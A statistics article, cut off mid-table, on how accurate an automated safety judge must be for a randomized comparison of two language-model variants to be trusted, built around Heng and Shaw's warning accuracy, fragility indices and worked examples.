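# How accurate an automated safety judge must be before a randomized comparison of two model variants can be trusted

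## Randomized comparisons, the two null hypotheses and judge errors

A safety evaluation of a language model usually measures the share of the model's responses that are harmful. A developer who plans to replace one version of a model with another wants to compare this rate between the two. The most reliable way is a randomized experiment, in which chance decides which version answers which conversation. These experiments can produce thousands of responses, more than people can read at a reasonable cost, so developers leave much of the labelling to an automated judge, typically another language model instructed to mark each response as harmful or safe. Judges make mistakes, which carry over into the comparison. How many mistakes the comparison can contain and still be trusted depends on the assumptions of the statistical test and the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

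In an invented example, an evaluator randomly assigns 1,000 of 2,000 conversations to variant A, the current model, and the other 1,000 to variant B, the new one. The judge then labels every response.

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Variant B | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 130 | 1,870 | 2,000 |

The flag rate is 8% for A and 5% for B, the new model. This difference could mean that B is safer, but it could also be due to chance, because some conversations are likely to draw a flag whichever model answers, and a random split can assign more of them to A. A statistical test measures how plausible chance is as an explanation.

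### Where the probabilities come from

Statisticians describe such an experiment with *potential outcomes*, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923. Each conversation has two potential outcomes, its label if A answers and its label if B answers. The evaluator observes only one of them, because only one variant answers. If a harmful label counts as 1 and a safe label as 0, the effect of switching a conversation from A to B is its label under B minus its label under A, which can be −1, 0 or 1. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (Ding and Dasgupta, 2015) describes the whole experiment, when labels are yes-or-no, with four unknown counts: the conversations that are harmful under both variants, under neither, under A only and under B only. The average effect is the "B only" count minus the "A only" count, divided by 2,000.

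The notation assumes that there is a single version of each variant and that the assignment of one conversation does not affect the label of another. Both assumptions should hold if the evaluator keeps each model's settings fixed and lets no memory pass between conversations.

Finite-population inference treats all these potential outcomes as fixed numbers and draws conclusions only about the 2,000 conversations in the study. The evaluator does not have to assume that these conversations are a random sample of everything users will ever type, but the result does not necessarily apply to next month's traffic. Language models sample their words, so the same request can produce different responses on different days. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that an analyst can condition on the potential outcomes even when they are random.

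If the outcomes are fixed, only the assignment is random, and the evaluator knows its probabilities exactly, having set them. Ronald Fisher illustrated this in 1935 with a lady who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, presented them in random order and asked her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone with no such ability would get all of them right with probability 1/70, or about 0.014. This probability follows from the random ordering of the cups, without any assumptions about tea or taste.

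### The test under the sharp null

Fisher's *sharp null* hypothesis is that the choice of variant changes no unit's outcome. In the example, this means that the judge would have given every conversation the same label had the other variant answered it. The hypothesis is useful because it is extreme enough to determine all the missing potential outcomes. The randomization test then goes as follows.

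1. Compute a statistic from the actual data. Here it is the number of flags under B, which is 50.
2. Fill in each missing label with the observed one, as the sharp null requires. The 130 flagged conversations are now flagged under any assignment.
3. Redraw the assignment, again sending 1,000 conversations to each variant, and count how many of the 130 flags land on B.
4. Repeat over all possible assignments. The p-value is the share of them in which the count is at least as far from its expected value as the real one.

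No computer could list every way of choosing 1,000 conversations from 2,000. For problems of this size EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Randomization Inference*, a guide from a network of political scientists, recommends thousands or tens of thousands of simulated assignments. With yes-or-no labels even that is unnecessary, because the count of flags under B follows a known distribution, the hypergeometric. It is the distribution of red balls in a draw of 1,000 from an urn with 130 red balls and 1,870 white ones. Its mean is 1,000 × 130 / 2,000 = 65, and its variance is

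1,000 × 130 × 1,870 × 1,000 / (2,000² × 1,999) ≈ 30.4,

which gives a standard deviation of about 5.5. The observed 50 lies 15 flags below the mean, so z = −15 / 5.51 ≈ −2.72, and the two-sided p-value from the normal curve is about 0.0065. (Summing the hypergeometric probabilities themselves gives about 0.0085. The normal curve ignores the fact that flags come in whole numbers.) At the usual 5% level the evaluator rejects the sharp null.

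The procedure guarantees that, if the sharp null is true, the probability of a p-value at or below any level u is at most u, whatever the sample size and whatever process generated the outcomes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that a simulated version keeps this guarantee if the analyst adds one to both the number of extreme assignments and the number of simulated assignments before dividing.

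Evaluators often sort conversations into groups first, by type of request for instance, and randomize within each group. The standard test for that design is the Mantel-Haenszel test. Its statistic is again the total number of flags under B, and its mean and variance are sums over the groups. A group of n conversations, with m assigned to B and K flags in all, contributes mK/n to the mean and

mK(n − K)(n − m) / (n²(n − 1))

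to the variance. Two familiar tests are special cases, as Heng and Shaw (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming*, explain. With a single group the procedure reduces to Fisher's exact test, and the formulas return the 65 and 30.4 above. With groups of two, one conversation for each variant, it reduces to McNemar's test. There only the discordant pairs matter, those in which the judge flags one response and passes the other, because under the sharp null a fair coin decides which variant gets the flag. If b pairs have the flag on B's side and c pairs have it on A's side, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The corresponding figure for the unpaired example is 2.72², or 7.4.

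### The weak null

Rejecting the sharp null means only that the choice of variant changed at least one label. Suppose that B avoids harm in 40 conversations where A would have caused it, and causes harm in 40 others where A would not have. The sharp null is false, yet the two models are equally harmful overall. This situation is not unusual, because new models tend to fix some failures and introduce others.

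Neyman's *weak null* is the hypothesis that the average effect over the units is zero, though single units may be affected. The natural estimate of the average effect is the difference in means, here 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, and over all possible assignments it is right on average. Neyman also worked out its variance:

S²(B)/1,000 + S²(A)/1,000 − S²(effect)/2,000.

The first two terms contain the variances of the potential outcomes under each variant, which the evaluator can estimate. The third contains the variance of the individual effects, which cannot be estimated directly because that would require both labels for the same conversation. Neyman left out the third term, so the variance estimate is too large whenever effects differ between units. This makes the test conservative, meaning that in large samples it rejects a true weak null no more often than it should.

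For the example, Neyman's variance estimate is 0.05 × 0.95/999 + 0.08 × 0.92/999 ≈ 0.000121. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points, z is again about −2.72, and a 95% confidence interval puts B's flag rate between 0.8 and 5.2 points below A's. For yes-or-no outcomes, Ding and Dasgupta prove that the missing term is at least |τ|(1 − |τ|)/(N − 1), where τ is the average effect and N the number of units. Subtracting an estimate of this bound from Neyman's estimate reduces the variance in the example by 12% and lowers the p-value to about 0.004, although they caution that the correction may understate the uncertainty in small samples.

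*A Paradox from Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2017) showed that the usual tests can reject the weak null without rejecting the sharp null, even though the sharp null implies the weak one and so should be rejected too. In one simulation with a continuous outcome, 70 of 100 units received the treatment and 30 did not. Over 1,000 random assignments, Neyman's test rejected the weak null 70 times, while Fisher's test rejected the sharp null only 8 times. The same can happen with paired yes-or-no outcomes. In a published set of 86 pairs, of which 24 were discordant and split 16 to 8, the one-sided p-value was 0.049 for Neyman's test and 0.076 for the exact version of Fisher's test.

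The cause is the standard error. Both tests start from the same difference in means, but Fisher's pools the two arms into one variance and Neyman's keeps them apart. In these cases the pooled variance is larger, so Fisher's test misses an effect. With unequal arms, it can also make the more serious error of declaring a difference when the averages are equal. For example, the judge might give each response a severity score instead of a yes or no. If only 200 of the 2,000 conversations go to B, and B's scores have the same average as A's but twice the standard deviation, the pooled variance is far too small. By a rough calculation, a sharp-null test at the 5% level would declare a difference in about one experiment in five, although the averages are equal.

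As a remedy, Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, recommend studentizing the test statistic by dividing the difference in means by Neyman's standard error, recomputed for every redrawn assignment. The test stays exact for the sharp null and becomes valid in large samples for the weak null.

The running example avoids this problem for two reasons. First, its arms are of equal size, which is enough when there are only two. Second, its labels are yes-or-no, so the mean of each arm, p, determines its variance, p(1 − p). If the weak null holds, the means are equal, so the variances are too, and pooling does no harm. The two z-values therefore agree to two decimals, and 0.0065 can serve as the p-value for either hypothesis. An evaluator who switched to severity scores or an uneven split would need to check again.

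### Four kinds of label and one misleading summary

All of these calculations use the judge's labels. Each response also has a true label, harmful or safe by the standard that the study cares about. A harmful response that the judge flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it passes is a false negative (FN). A safe response that the judge passes is a true negative (TN), and one that it flags is a false positive (FP). The common measures of a judge are ratios of these counts:

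- Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes, TN / (TN + FP). One minus specificity is the false-alarm rate.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags carry no information.
- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

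Accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness when harms are rare. If a share h of responses is harmful, accuracy equals h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × specificity. When h is 6%, specificity has 94% of the weight, so a judge that flags nothing is 94% accurate. Its J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is zero, and it would show no difference between A and B even if one were more harmful. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is only 90% accurate, but its J is 0.8 and it could support a comparison.

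Audits of working judges show how much this matters. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of past tasks, compared a judge built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 with human labels on 855 pairs of responses, one given without memory and one with it. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) checked automated judges on 1,435 responses to harmless prompts. The judges flagged 352 responses as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as human raters did, which implies that the raters flagged about 45. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two candidate judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The table gives measures calculated from the published counts and rates.

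| Judge and material | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, responses without memory | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 95% | 90% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, responses with memory | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 87% | 79% |
| Collot and colleagues, more sensitive judge | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 85% | 92% |
| Collot and colleagues, more specific judge | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 90% | 92% |
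| *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, harmless prompts | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.34 | about 76% | about 97% |

In three of the five rows, using the judge is less accurate than using no judge. Even in the best row, 35 of the 114 responses the judge flagged were safe. When harm is rare, most responses are safe, so a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

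Collot and colleagues argue that developers should choose judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and ranks judges in the same order. They favor J because it is the fraction of a true difference in harm rates that remains in the judged rates, provided that the judge errs equally on both models. Of their two judges, the more sensitive one has the higher J and the other has the higher accuracy. Their argument against accuracy is sound, but J doesn't account for the noise that false alarms add. The more sensitive judge flags 196 responses in 1,000, most of them wrongly, while the other flags 116. Dividing each judge's J by the standard deviation of its labels gives 1.55 and 1.53, so the two are practically equal for detecting a small difference at that harm rate. At a harm rate of 2%, the more specific judge would be better.

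A judge's sensitivity and specificity also vary with the responses it grades. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the same judge had a false-alarm rate of 4.5% on responses without memory and 16.5% on responses with it. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, found that one judge, PolyGuard, disagreed with the reference labels in 32.1% of cases in one harm category and 94.6% in another. Transforming the queries increased disagreement in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category. A model helped produce the reference labels, and experts audited samples of them, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels. Still, differences this large make it risky to apply a judge's error rates from one set of responses to another.

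### Judged labels and true labels

The randomization test's guarantee holds whatever labels it uses. With the judge's labels, the p-value of 0.0065 is evidence against the hypothesis that the choice of variant changes no *flag*, but a developer deciding whether to release B cares about harm.

The null hypothesis of equal flag rates can be false even when the null hypothesis of equal harm is true. Suppose that each variant produced 80 harmful responses, but B's harmful advice has a calm, professional tone that the judge tends to pass. The judge catches all 80 of A's harmful responses and misses 30 of B's. The counts are then 80 and 50, as in the example, and the p-value is the same, although there is no difference in harm. This judge is right about 1,970 of 2,000 responses, an accuracy of 98.5%. If a judge of the same accuracy instead missed 15 harmful responses from each variant, the true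 counts behind the 80 and 50 flags would be 95 and 65. A test on the true labels would give a p-value of about 0.013, so the conclusion that A is more harmful would still hold.

The judge's accuracy alone can establish that the verdict about harm is right only if it is high enough to rule out every damaging arrangement of the errors. Heng and Shaw call the minimum accuracy needed for this the warning accuracy. Below it, whether the verdict is right depends on how the errors are distributed.

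## The worst-case view: the judge must beat the warning accuracy

Most statistical methods for mislabelled outcomes need a model of how the errors arise, whereas a randomization test makes no assumptions about the outcomes. Heng and Shaw wanted to learn as much as possible before adding such a model. Their method, first posted as a preprint in 2022 and published in the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* in 2025, lets the errors fall anywhere, including where they would most affect the result, and finds the smallest number that could change the test's conclusion.

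Errors in experiments are often lopsided, which is a good reason to fear the worst case. Patients who know they received the real treatment may report improvements they did not have. Some treatments make a disease easier or harder to detect, which distorts the comparison even if nobody knows who received what. An automated judge could go wrong in similar ways if it recognized one model's style or passed harmful advice because the tone was calm, as in the earlier example. An evaluator who cannot rule this out has no basis for assuming the errors cancel.

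### Four definitions

The *minimal alteration number* is the smallest number of wrong labels that could reverse the verdict. The *warning accuracy* expresses the same limit as a share of all labels. Formally, it is the highest accuracy that the judged labels could have if the true labels led to a different verdict:

warning accuracy = max { accuracy of the judged labels, over all lists of true labels that change the verdict }.

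The maximum is taken over every possible list of true labels, with the actual assignment held fixed. With N units, the minimal alteration number is (1 − warning accuracy) × N.

If the judge's accuracy exceeds the warning accuracy, its labelling errors cannot have changed the verdict, so a lower warning accuracy is better because it is easier to exceed. This guarantee covers only labelling errors, and the test still has its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

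A *sensitive set* is a smallest possible set of units whose mislabelling would reverse the verdict. The *sensitivity weights* (unrelated to a judge's sensitivity) are the shares of such a set that are false positives and false negatives in each arm, four numbers that add up to one.

### Eight wrong labels in the running example

In the running example, with 80 flags for A and 50 for B, the test statistic (z squared) is 7.40, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

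Suppose that the judge missed x harmful responses from B. B's true count is then 50 + x, and its expected value under the null rises from 65 to 65 + x/2. Each missed harm therefore closes the gap of 15 by half a response. It also raises the variance slightly, because there are now more harms for chance to distribute. The statistic becomes

(15 − x/2)² × 7,996 / ((130 + x)(1,870 − x)),

where 7,996 is 4 × 1,999. Seven missed harms leave it at 4.14, which is still significant, and eight bring it down to 3.77.

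| Harms missed in B | False alarms in A | True harms in A and B | Statistic | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 and 50 | 7.40 | yes |
| 7 | 0 | 80 and 57 | 4.14 | yes |
| 8 | 0 | 80 and 58 | 3.77 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 79 and 57 | 3.82 | no |
| 6 | 2 | 78 and 56 | 3.87 | yes |
| 0 | 8 | 72 and 50 | 4.22 | yes |
| 0 | 10 | 70 and 50 | 3.54 | no |

The minimal alteration number is 8, so the warning accuracy is 1,992/2,000, or 99.6%. A false alarm in A narrows the gap as much as a missed harm in B, but it lowers the variance, while a missed harm in B raises it. A false alarm in A therefore weakens the result slightly less, and it takes ten of them to reverse the verdict without any missed harms. Missed harms in A and false alarms in B would widen the gap, so they never appear in the worst case.

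A sensitive set here consists of either eight missed harms in B, or seven missed harms in B plus one false alarm in A, so the weight on missed harms in B is either 1 or 7/8. The weights are therefore not always unique, contrary to Heng and Shaw's claim that all sensitive sets share the same weights. They reason that exchanging interchangeable units turns any sensitive set into any other, but no such exchange turns a missed harm in B into a false alarm in A. The difference hardly matters in this case, since missed harms in B are the main danger in both kinds of set.

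A threshold of 99.6% is very demanding. The judges in the audits described earlier were about 76% to 95% accurate, and even a judge with 95% accuracy would get 100 of the 2,000 labels wrong. The eight errors could also be ordinary misses, with the judge catching all of A's harmful responses but only 50 of B's 58 (86%).

"Reversal" here means only that the difference stops being significant. With eight missed harms counted, A still has 80 harmful responses and B has 58, and the p-value rises from 0.0065 to 0.052. It would take 30 errors to make the two models equally harmful. For B to be significantly *more* harmful than A, at least 48 labels would have to be wrong, all of them false alarms in A, which is an accuracy of 97.6%. A developer who only wants to avoid releasing a worse model can use this lower threshold, but none of the audited judges reached it either.

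The same analysis can guide a human check of the labels. Heng and Shaw recommend prioritizing the type of error with the largest weight and units in a sensitive set. In the running example, any of B's 950 unflagged responses and any of A's 80 flagged ones could belong to such a set. If people read these 1,030 responses and the difference remained significant after corrections, they could skip the other 970, almost half the total, because correcting errors there could only strengthen the verdict. The analysis can't single out a few decisive responses, because the test treats all responses within each group alike.

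### A smaller p-value can be more fragile

The p-value does not measure how easily label errors could overturn a result, as Heng and Shaw show with two small examples. In the first, one unit receives the treatment and 1,000 do not, and only the treated unit has a positive outcome. Under the sharp null, the chance that the single positive outcome falls on the treated unit is 1/1,001, so the p-value is below 0.001. But if that one label is wrong, there are no positive outcomes and the p-value is 1. The warning accuracy is therefore 1,000/1,001.

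Their other example compares two experiments with 17 units each, sorted into three groups, and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| | Treated units per group | Positive outcomes | p-value | Warning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 2 of 3, 1 of 6, 1 of 8 | all 4 treated units, no others | 1/144 | 16/17 (94%) |
| Study 2 | 1 of 7, 3 of 5, 2 of 5 | the 5 treated units in the last two groups, no others | 1/100 | 15/17 (88%) |

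Study 1 has the smaller p-value but withstands fewer labeling errors. Its p-value is the product of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/8, the chances that the positive outcomes in each group would all fall on treated units. The 1/8 depends on a single label, and if that label is wrong, the factor drops out and the p-value rises to 1/18, or 0.056. In Study 2, the evidence comes from two groups with several positive outcomes each, so correcting any one label leaves the p-value at 0.04 or less.

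The same thing happens in large samples. Grimes and Boonstra (2022), in *The ellipse of insignificance, a refined fragility index*, compare two invented studies with 1,000 people per arm and chi-square values of about 100. One has 770 events against 550, the other 144 against 20. They calculate that the first result could withstand errors in 8.9% of the sample and the second in 5.0%. The second figure is slightly too high because their method finds the nearest point on an ellipse, which is not always the point with the fewest errors. Their own table shows that 95 errors in the control arm, or 4.8% of the sample, are enough to make the second result non-significant. A p-value measures how surprising the labels would be if the treatment did nothing, not how many labels would have to be wrong to overturn the result. That number tends to be small when outcomes are rare.

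### The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial

Heng and Shaw developed their method with a puzzling result from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial in mind. The trial enrolled men aged 55 or older at 221 sites and, within each site, randomly assigned them to take the drug finasteride or a placebo. Doctors followed the men for seven years, with a biopsy planned at the end for everyone not yet diagnosed with cancer. Fewer men on finasteride developed prostate cancer, but more of them developed the more aggressive, high-grade form. It would be strange for a drug to prevent a cancer while promoting its worst form, and researchers suspected that diagnostic errors explained at least one of the findings.

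| | Any prostate cancer | High-grade prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Finasteride | 803 of 4,368 (18.4%) | 280 of 4,358 (6.4%) |
| Placebo | 1,147 of 4,692 (24.4%) | 237 of 4,679 (5.1%) |
| p-value (Mantel-Haenszel test) | 4.66 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0068 |
| Minimal alteration number | 147 | 11 |
| Warning accuracy | 98.37% | 99.88% |
| Errors in a sensitive set | 132 missed cancers on finasteride, 15 false positives on placebo | 9 missed cancers on placebo, 2 false positives on finasteride |

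The two warning accuracies are only 1.5 percentage points apart, but overturning the first finding takes 13 times as many errors as overturning the second. Even so, the threshold alone would not be enough to establish the first finding, because a biopsy samples only a small part of the prostate and nobody could simply assume that the diagnoses were more than 98.4% accurate.

Different kinds of error would overturn the two findings. Finasteride shrinks the prostate, which makes a biopsy more likely to hit an existing tumor, and it also makes the grading of tumors more accurate. Doctors should therefore have missed more cancers among the men on placebo. To overturn the first finding with the errors in the table, they would have had to do the opposite, catching only 803 of 935 cancers on finasteride (86%) and every one on placebo. The second finding would not hold if they had missed slightly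 more high-grade cancers on placebo, as expected, catching 237 of 246 there (96%) and all of those on finasteride, with two false positives.

Heng and Shaw conclude that the protective effect is the more reliable finding, and that the apparent increase in high-grade cancer may come from better detection. They recommend a validation study and note that earlier work by doctors and biostatisticians had suggested the same conclusions. Their argument is convincing, but it depends on medical knowledge as much as on the calculation. Heng and Shaw used the calculation to identify which errors would matter, and knowledge of how finasteride affects biopsies to judge which of those errors were plausible. An evaluator of language models similarly needs some evidence on whether the judge is more likely to miss B's harmful responses than A's.

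### The fragility index in medicine

Clinical researchers already use a simpler relative of the minimal alteration number, called the *fragility index*. To compute it for a significant result, Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, take the arm with fewer events and change patients from non-event to event, one at a time, until the p-value of Fisher's exact test reaches 0.05. The index is the number of patients changed. Feinstein proposed a forerunner in 1990 that shifts one event in each arm.

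Among 399 trials with significant results in five leading medical journals, the median fragility index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 162 of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, that number exceeded the index. One trial with an index of 1 tested intravenous magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks and found 24% fewer deaths. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Two more recent medians are lower. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* (Itaya, Isobe and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 4 in 47 trials, and *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* (2025) found a median of 3 across 18 reviews of orthopaedic subspecialties.

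The running example has an index of 7, which is ordinary for a trial. The exact test is a little stricter than the chi-square criterion and already gives a p-value of about 0.052 with 80 harms against 57. The index is less complete than the minimal alteration number because it covers errors in only one arm and one direction.

The index is also a count of events, not a share. Walsh and colleagues invent two trials that both have a p-value of 0.02. In one, 1 of 100 treated patients has a heart attack, against 9 of 100 on placebo. In the other, 200 of 4,000 treated patients do, against 250 of 4,000 on placebo. A single additional event raises the first p-value to 0.06 but barely affects the second, and it takes nine to overturn the larger trial. Yet nine errors among 8,000 patients are a smaller share than one among 200, so the larger trial needs labels that are more than 99.89% accurate, and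 the smaller one more than 99.5%. The count is the better guide if the danger is a few isolated accidents, but a judge makes errors at a certain rate, and so makes more of them the more responses it labels. The share is therefore the better measure for a judge.

Critics of the index raise objections that also apply to the warning accuracy. One is that clinical trials are fragile by design, because researchers enroll only as many patients as they need to detect the expected effect. Grimes and Boonstra report this objection, along with replies that well-designed trials do not always have a low index. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way the index selects the patients whose outcomes it changes can make it harder to interpret, and proposes a version that selects them at random.

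A more basic complaint is that the index still depends on statistical significance. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed when a correspondent raised this, calling the index "a clever idea but built on a foundation of sand" (*Fragility index is too fragile*, 2017). The complaint is a strong one, because the eighth missed harm in the running example moves the p-value only from about 0.04 to 0.05, and nothing important changes at 0.05. But a developer who has decided to act on significance needs to know how easily the result could lose it.

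To get around this problem, Heng and Shaw suggest assuming a minimum accuracy for the judge and finding the worst confidence interval that any compatible set of true labels could produce. They leave this to future work. In the running example, the ordinary 95% interval puts B's harm rate between 0.8 and 5.2 percentage points below A's. If up to 1% of the labels may be wrong, the possible intervals together range from 7.3 points below A's rate to 1.3 points above it. This range is more informative than a verdict that flips at the eighth error, because it shows how much more harmful than A the variant B could be if the labels are wrong.

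### Dropping votes from leaderboards

Comparisons of language models can be far more fragile than the one in the running example. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The votes are turned into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each language model a score. The difference between two scores determines how often one language model beats the other. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model on top.

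| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena made two versions of GPT-4 swap places in the ranking. Both votes were losses by one of those versions, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, was much more robust. Neither human nor automated judging was consistently more fragile than the other.

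These figures are not directly comparable with a minimal alteration number. Huang and colleagues delete votes rather than relabel them, and reversing a vote would typically move a ranking further than deleting it. The two operations differ less in the running example, where harms are rare. The result would lose significance if ten of A's flagged responses were deleted or if eight were relabelled. Huang and colleagues also use an approximation to choose which votes to delete. They confirm each change by recomputing the ranking, so the changes are real, but the search could have missed a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking.

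The main reason for the gap between 0.003% and the running example's 0.4% is that a ranking, unlike a significance test, has no built-in margin. If two models are practically tied, almost any change can swap them, which doesn't show that the whole ranking is worthless. Huang and colleagues repeated the check with rankings based on confidence intervals and still found leaderboards where the sole leader lost its position after a small share of votes was removed.

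### Below the threshold

A judge that falls short of the warning accuracy may still have produced the right verdict. If eight wrong labels fell at random among the 2,000 responses, they would reverse the running example's verdict only about four times in a thousand, because at least seven would have to fall on B's unflagged responses and only some positions would work for the eighth. Real judges' errors are unlikely to be this random, but they are just as unlikely to all work against the verdict.

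Heng and Shaw offer the warning accuracy as a caution, which researchers should read together with the weights and whatever they know about the errors. They consider the evidence weaker if the warning accuracy is high and errors are probably common, or if the error type with the dominant weight is also the one to expect in practice. They consider it stronger if the warning accuracy is low and errors are rare. Other combinations have no immediate implication and may call for a validation study. Most comparisons by an automated judge will probably have a high warning accuracy and many errors, so warnings will be common. An evaluator who treated every warning as a refutation would have to discard almost every result.

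Excluding implausible error patterns makes the warning more discriminating. Heng and Shaw calculate the warning accuracy with an optimization program, so these exclusions can be added as constraints, such as a limit on how much the counts of the four error types may differ. The effect is large in the running example.

| Restriction on the errors | Fewest errors that reverse the verdict | Warning accuracy |
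|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 99.6% |
| Neither variant has more than twice as many missed harms as the other, and likewise for false alarms | 21 | 98.95% |
| Both variants have equally many missed harms and equally many false alarms | 142 | 92.9% |

In the last row, errors cannot close the gap between the variants. They can reverse the verdict only by adding 71 harms to each side, enough that chance could plausibly explain the difference between 151 and 121. A judge with 95% accuracy would meet this threshold but fall far short of the other two. For this comparison, knowing that the errors are evenly spread therefore helps more than a few extra points of accuracy.

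An evaluator who adds any such restriction, however, loses the method's main advantage, which is that it requires no assumptions about the judge's errors. The judge's overall accuracy cannot justify the restriction, so the evaluator has to check the judge's labels separately for each variant.

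## Calculating the warning accuracy for unpaired and paired comparisons

The running example has only one group of conversations, so we can find the eight errors that reverse its result by trying combinations of missed harms and false alarms. With dozens of groups, there are too many combinations to try. Heng and Shaw therefore write the search as an *integer program*, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and run a solver on it.

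### The optimization problem

Let y*ᵢ be the judged label of response i, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, and let yᵢ be a candidate for its true label. The evaluator knows every y*ᵢ, and the solver chooses every yᵢ. The program is

maximize (1/N) × Σ [ y*ᵢyᵢ + (1 − y*ᵢ)(1 − yᵢ) ]

subject to (T − E)² ≤ 3.84 × V.

The square bracket equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they differ, so the first line is the accuracy the judge would have if the candidate labels were true. In the second line, T is the number of harmful responses under B, and E and V are its mean and variance under the sharp null. All three are calculated from the candidate labels, not the judged ones. The condition keeps only the lists of candidate labels for which the difference would not be significant at the 5% level. The warning accuracy is the highest accuracy among those lists.

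For a comparison that was not significant, the inequality is reversed, and the program finds the smallest number of errors that could have hidden a difference. For example, if the judge had flagged 70 of A's responses and 50 of B's, the statistic would be 3.54, just short of significance, and correcting a single false alarm in B would raise it to 3.94, which is significant. Heng and Shaw focus on significant results, where they think the analysis is usually more useful. They also note that changing the second line adapts the program to any other test whose statistic is approximately normal in large samples.

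### Why the direct program fails, and two remedies

The running example has 2,000 unknown labels, so there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ candidate lists, a number with 603 digits. A solver may still cope with this many, because it normally fixes some unknowns and discards whole families of candidates that cannot beat the best one so far. The greater difficulty is that most of the candidates are equivalent to each other. Swapping the true labels of two unflagged responses from B changes neither the accuracy nor the test. There are about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose which eight of B's 950 unflagged responses were the missed harms, all equally good, so the solver has no basis for discarding any of them. Specialists in integer programming call this the "curse of symmetry".

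For designs with large groups, the remedy is to count responses instead of labelling them one by one. The running example then needs only four unknowns: the number of truly harmful responses among A's 80 flagged ones (a₁), A's 920 unflagged ones (a₀), B's 50 flagged ones (b₁) and B's 950 unflagged ones (b₀). The number of correct labels is

a₁ + (920 − a₀) + b₁ + (950 − b₀).

The total number of harms is H = a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁. T is b₀ + b₁, E is H/2 and V is H(2,000 − H)/7,996. One solution is a₁ = 80, a₀ = 0, b₁ = 50 and b₀ = 8. With these counts, 1,992 labels are correct and (T − E)² = (58 − 69)² = 121, just below the limit of 123.4. A stratified experiment needs four such counts for each group, or 884 for the 221 sites of the prostate cancer trial.

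Counting within groups helps little with matched pairs. A thousand pairs would need 4,000 counts, and pairs with the same judged labels are now interchangeable. Heng and Shaw's second remedy, which they call the dictionary method, lists every combination of judged and true labels that a group can have and counts only how many groups have each. A pair has four possible patterns of judged labels (both flagged, only A, only B, neither) and four possible patterns of true labels, so the list has 16 entries however many pairs there are.

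Neither method suits every design. For the unpaired running example, the dictionary method would need a list of 921 × 81 × 951 × 51 entries, about 3.6 billion. Heng and Shaw choose between the two methods based on whether most of the symmetry lies within the groups or between them.

*siyuheng/RIOM* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) is a free R package that calculates the warning accuracy and the sensitivity weights. An evaluator with a single group can instead use a spreadsheet, adding one missed harm at a time until the statistic falls below 3.84.

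### A thousand matched pairs

Suppose that the evaluator had instead formed 1,000 pairs of similar conversations and tossed a coin in each pair to decide which one B would answer. (Many evaluators give both models the same prompt, which raises a separate question about what was randomized.) The flag totals are the same as before, 80 for A and 50 for B. The judge flags both responses in 20 pairs, only A's in 60, only B's in 30 and neither in 890. McNemar's statistic uses only the 90 discordant pairs:

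(30 − 60)² / (30 + 60) = 10.0.

Four kinds of single error weaken this result.

| Pair as judged | Number of pairs | Error | True pattern | Change in discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flagged | 890 | missed harm in B | harmful only in B | one more |
| Both flagged | 20 | false alarm in A | harmful only in B | one more |
| Only A flagged | 60 | missed harm in B | both harmful | one fewer |
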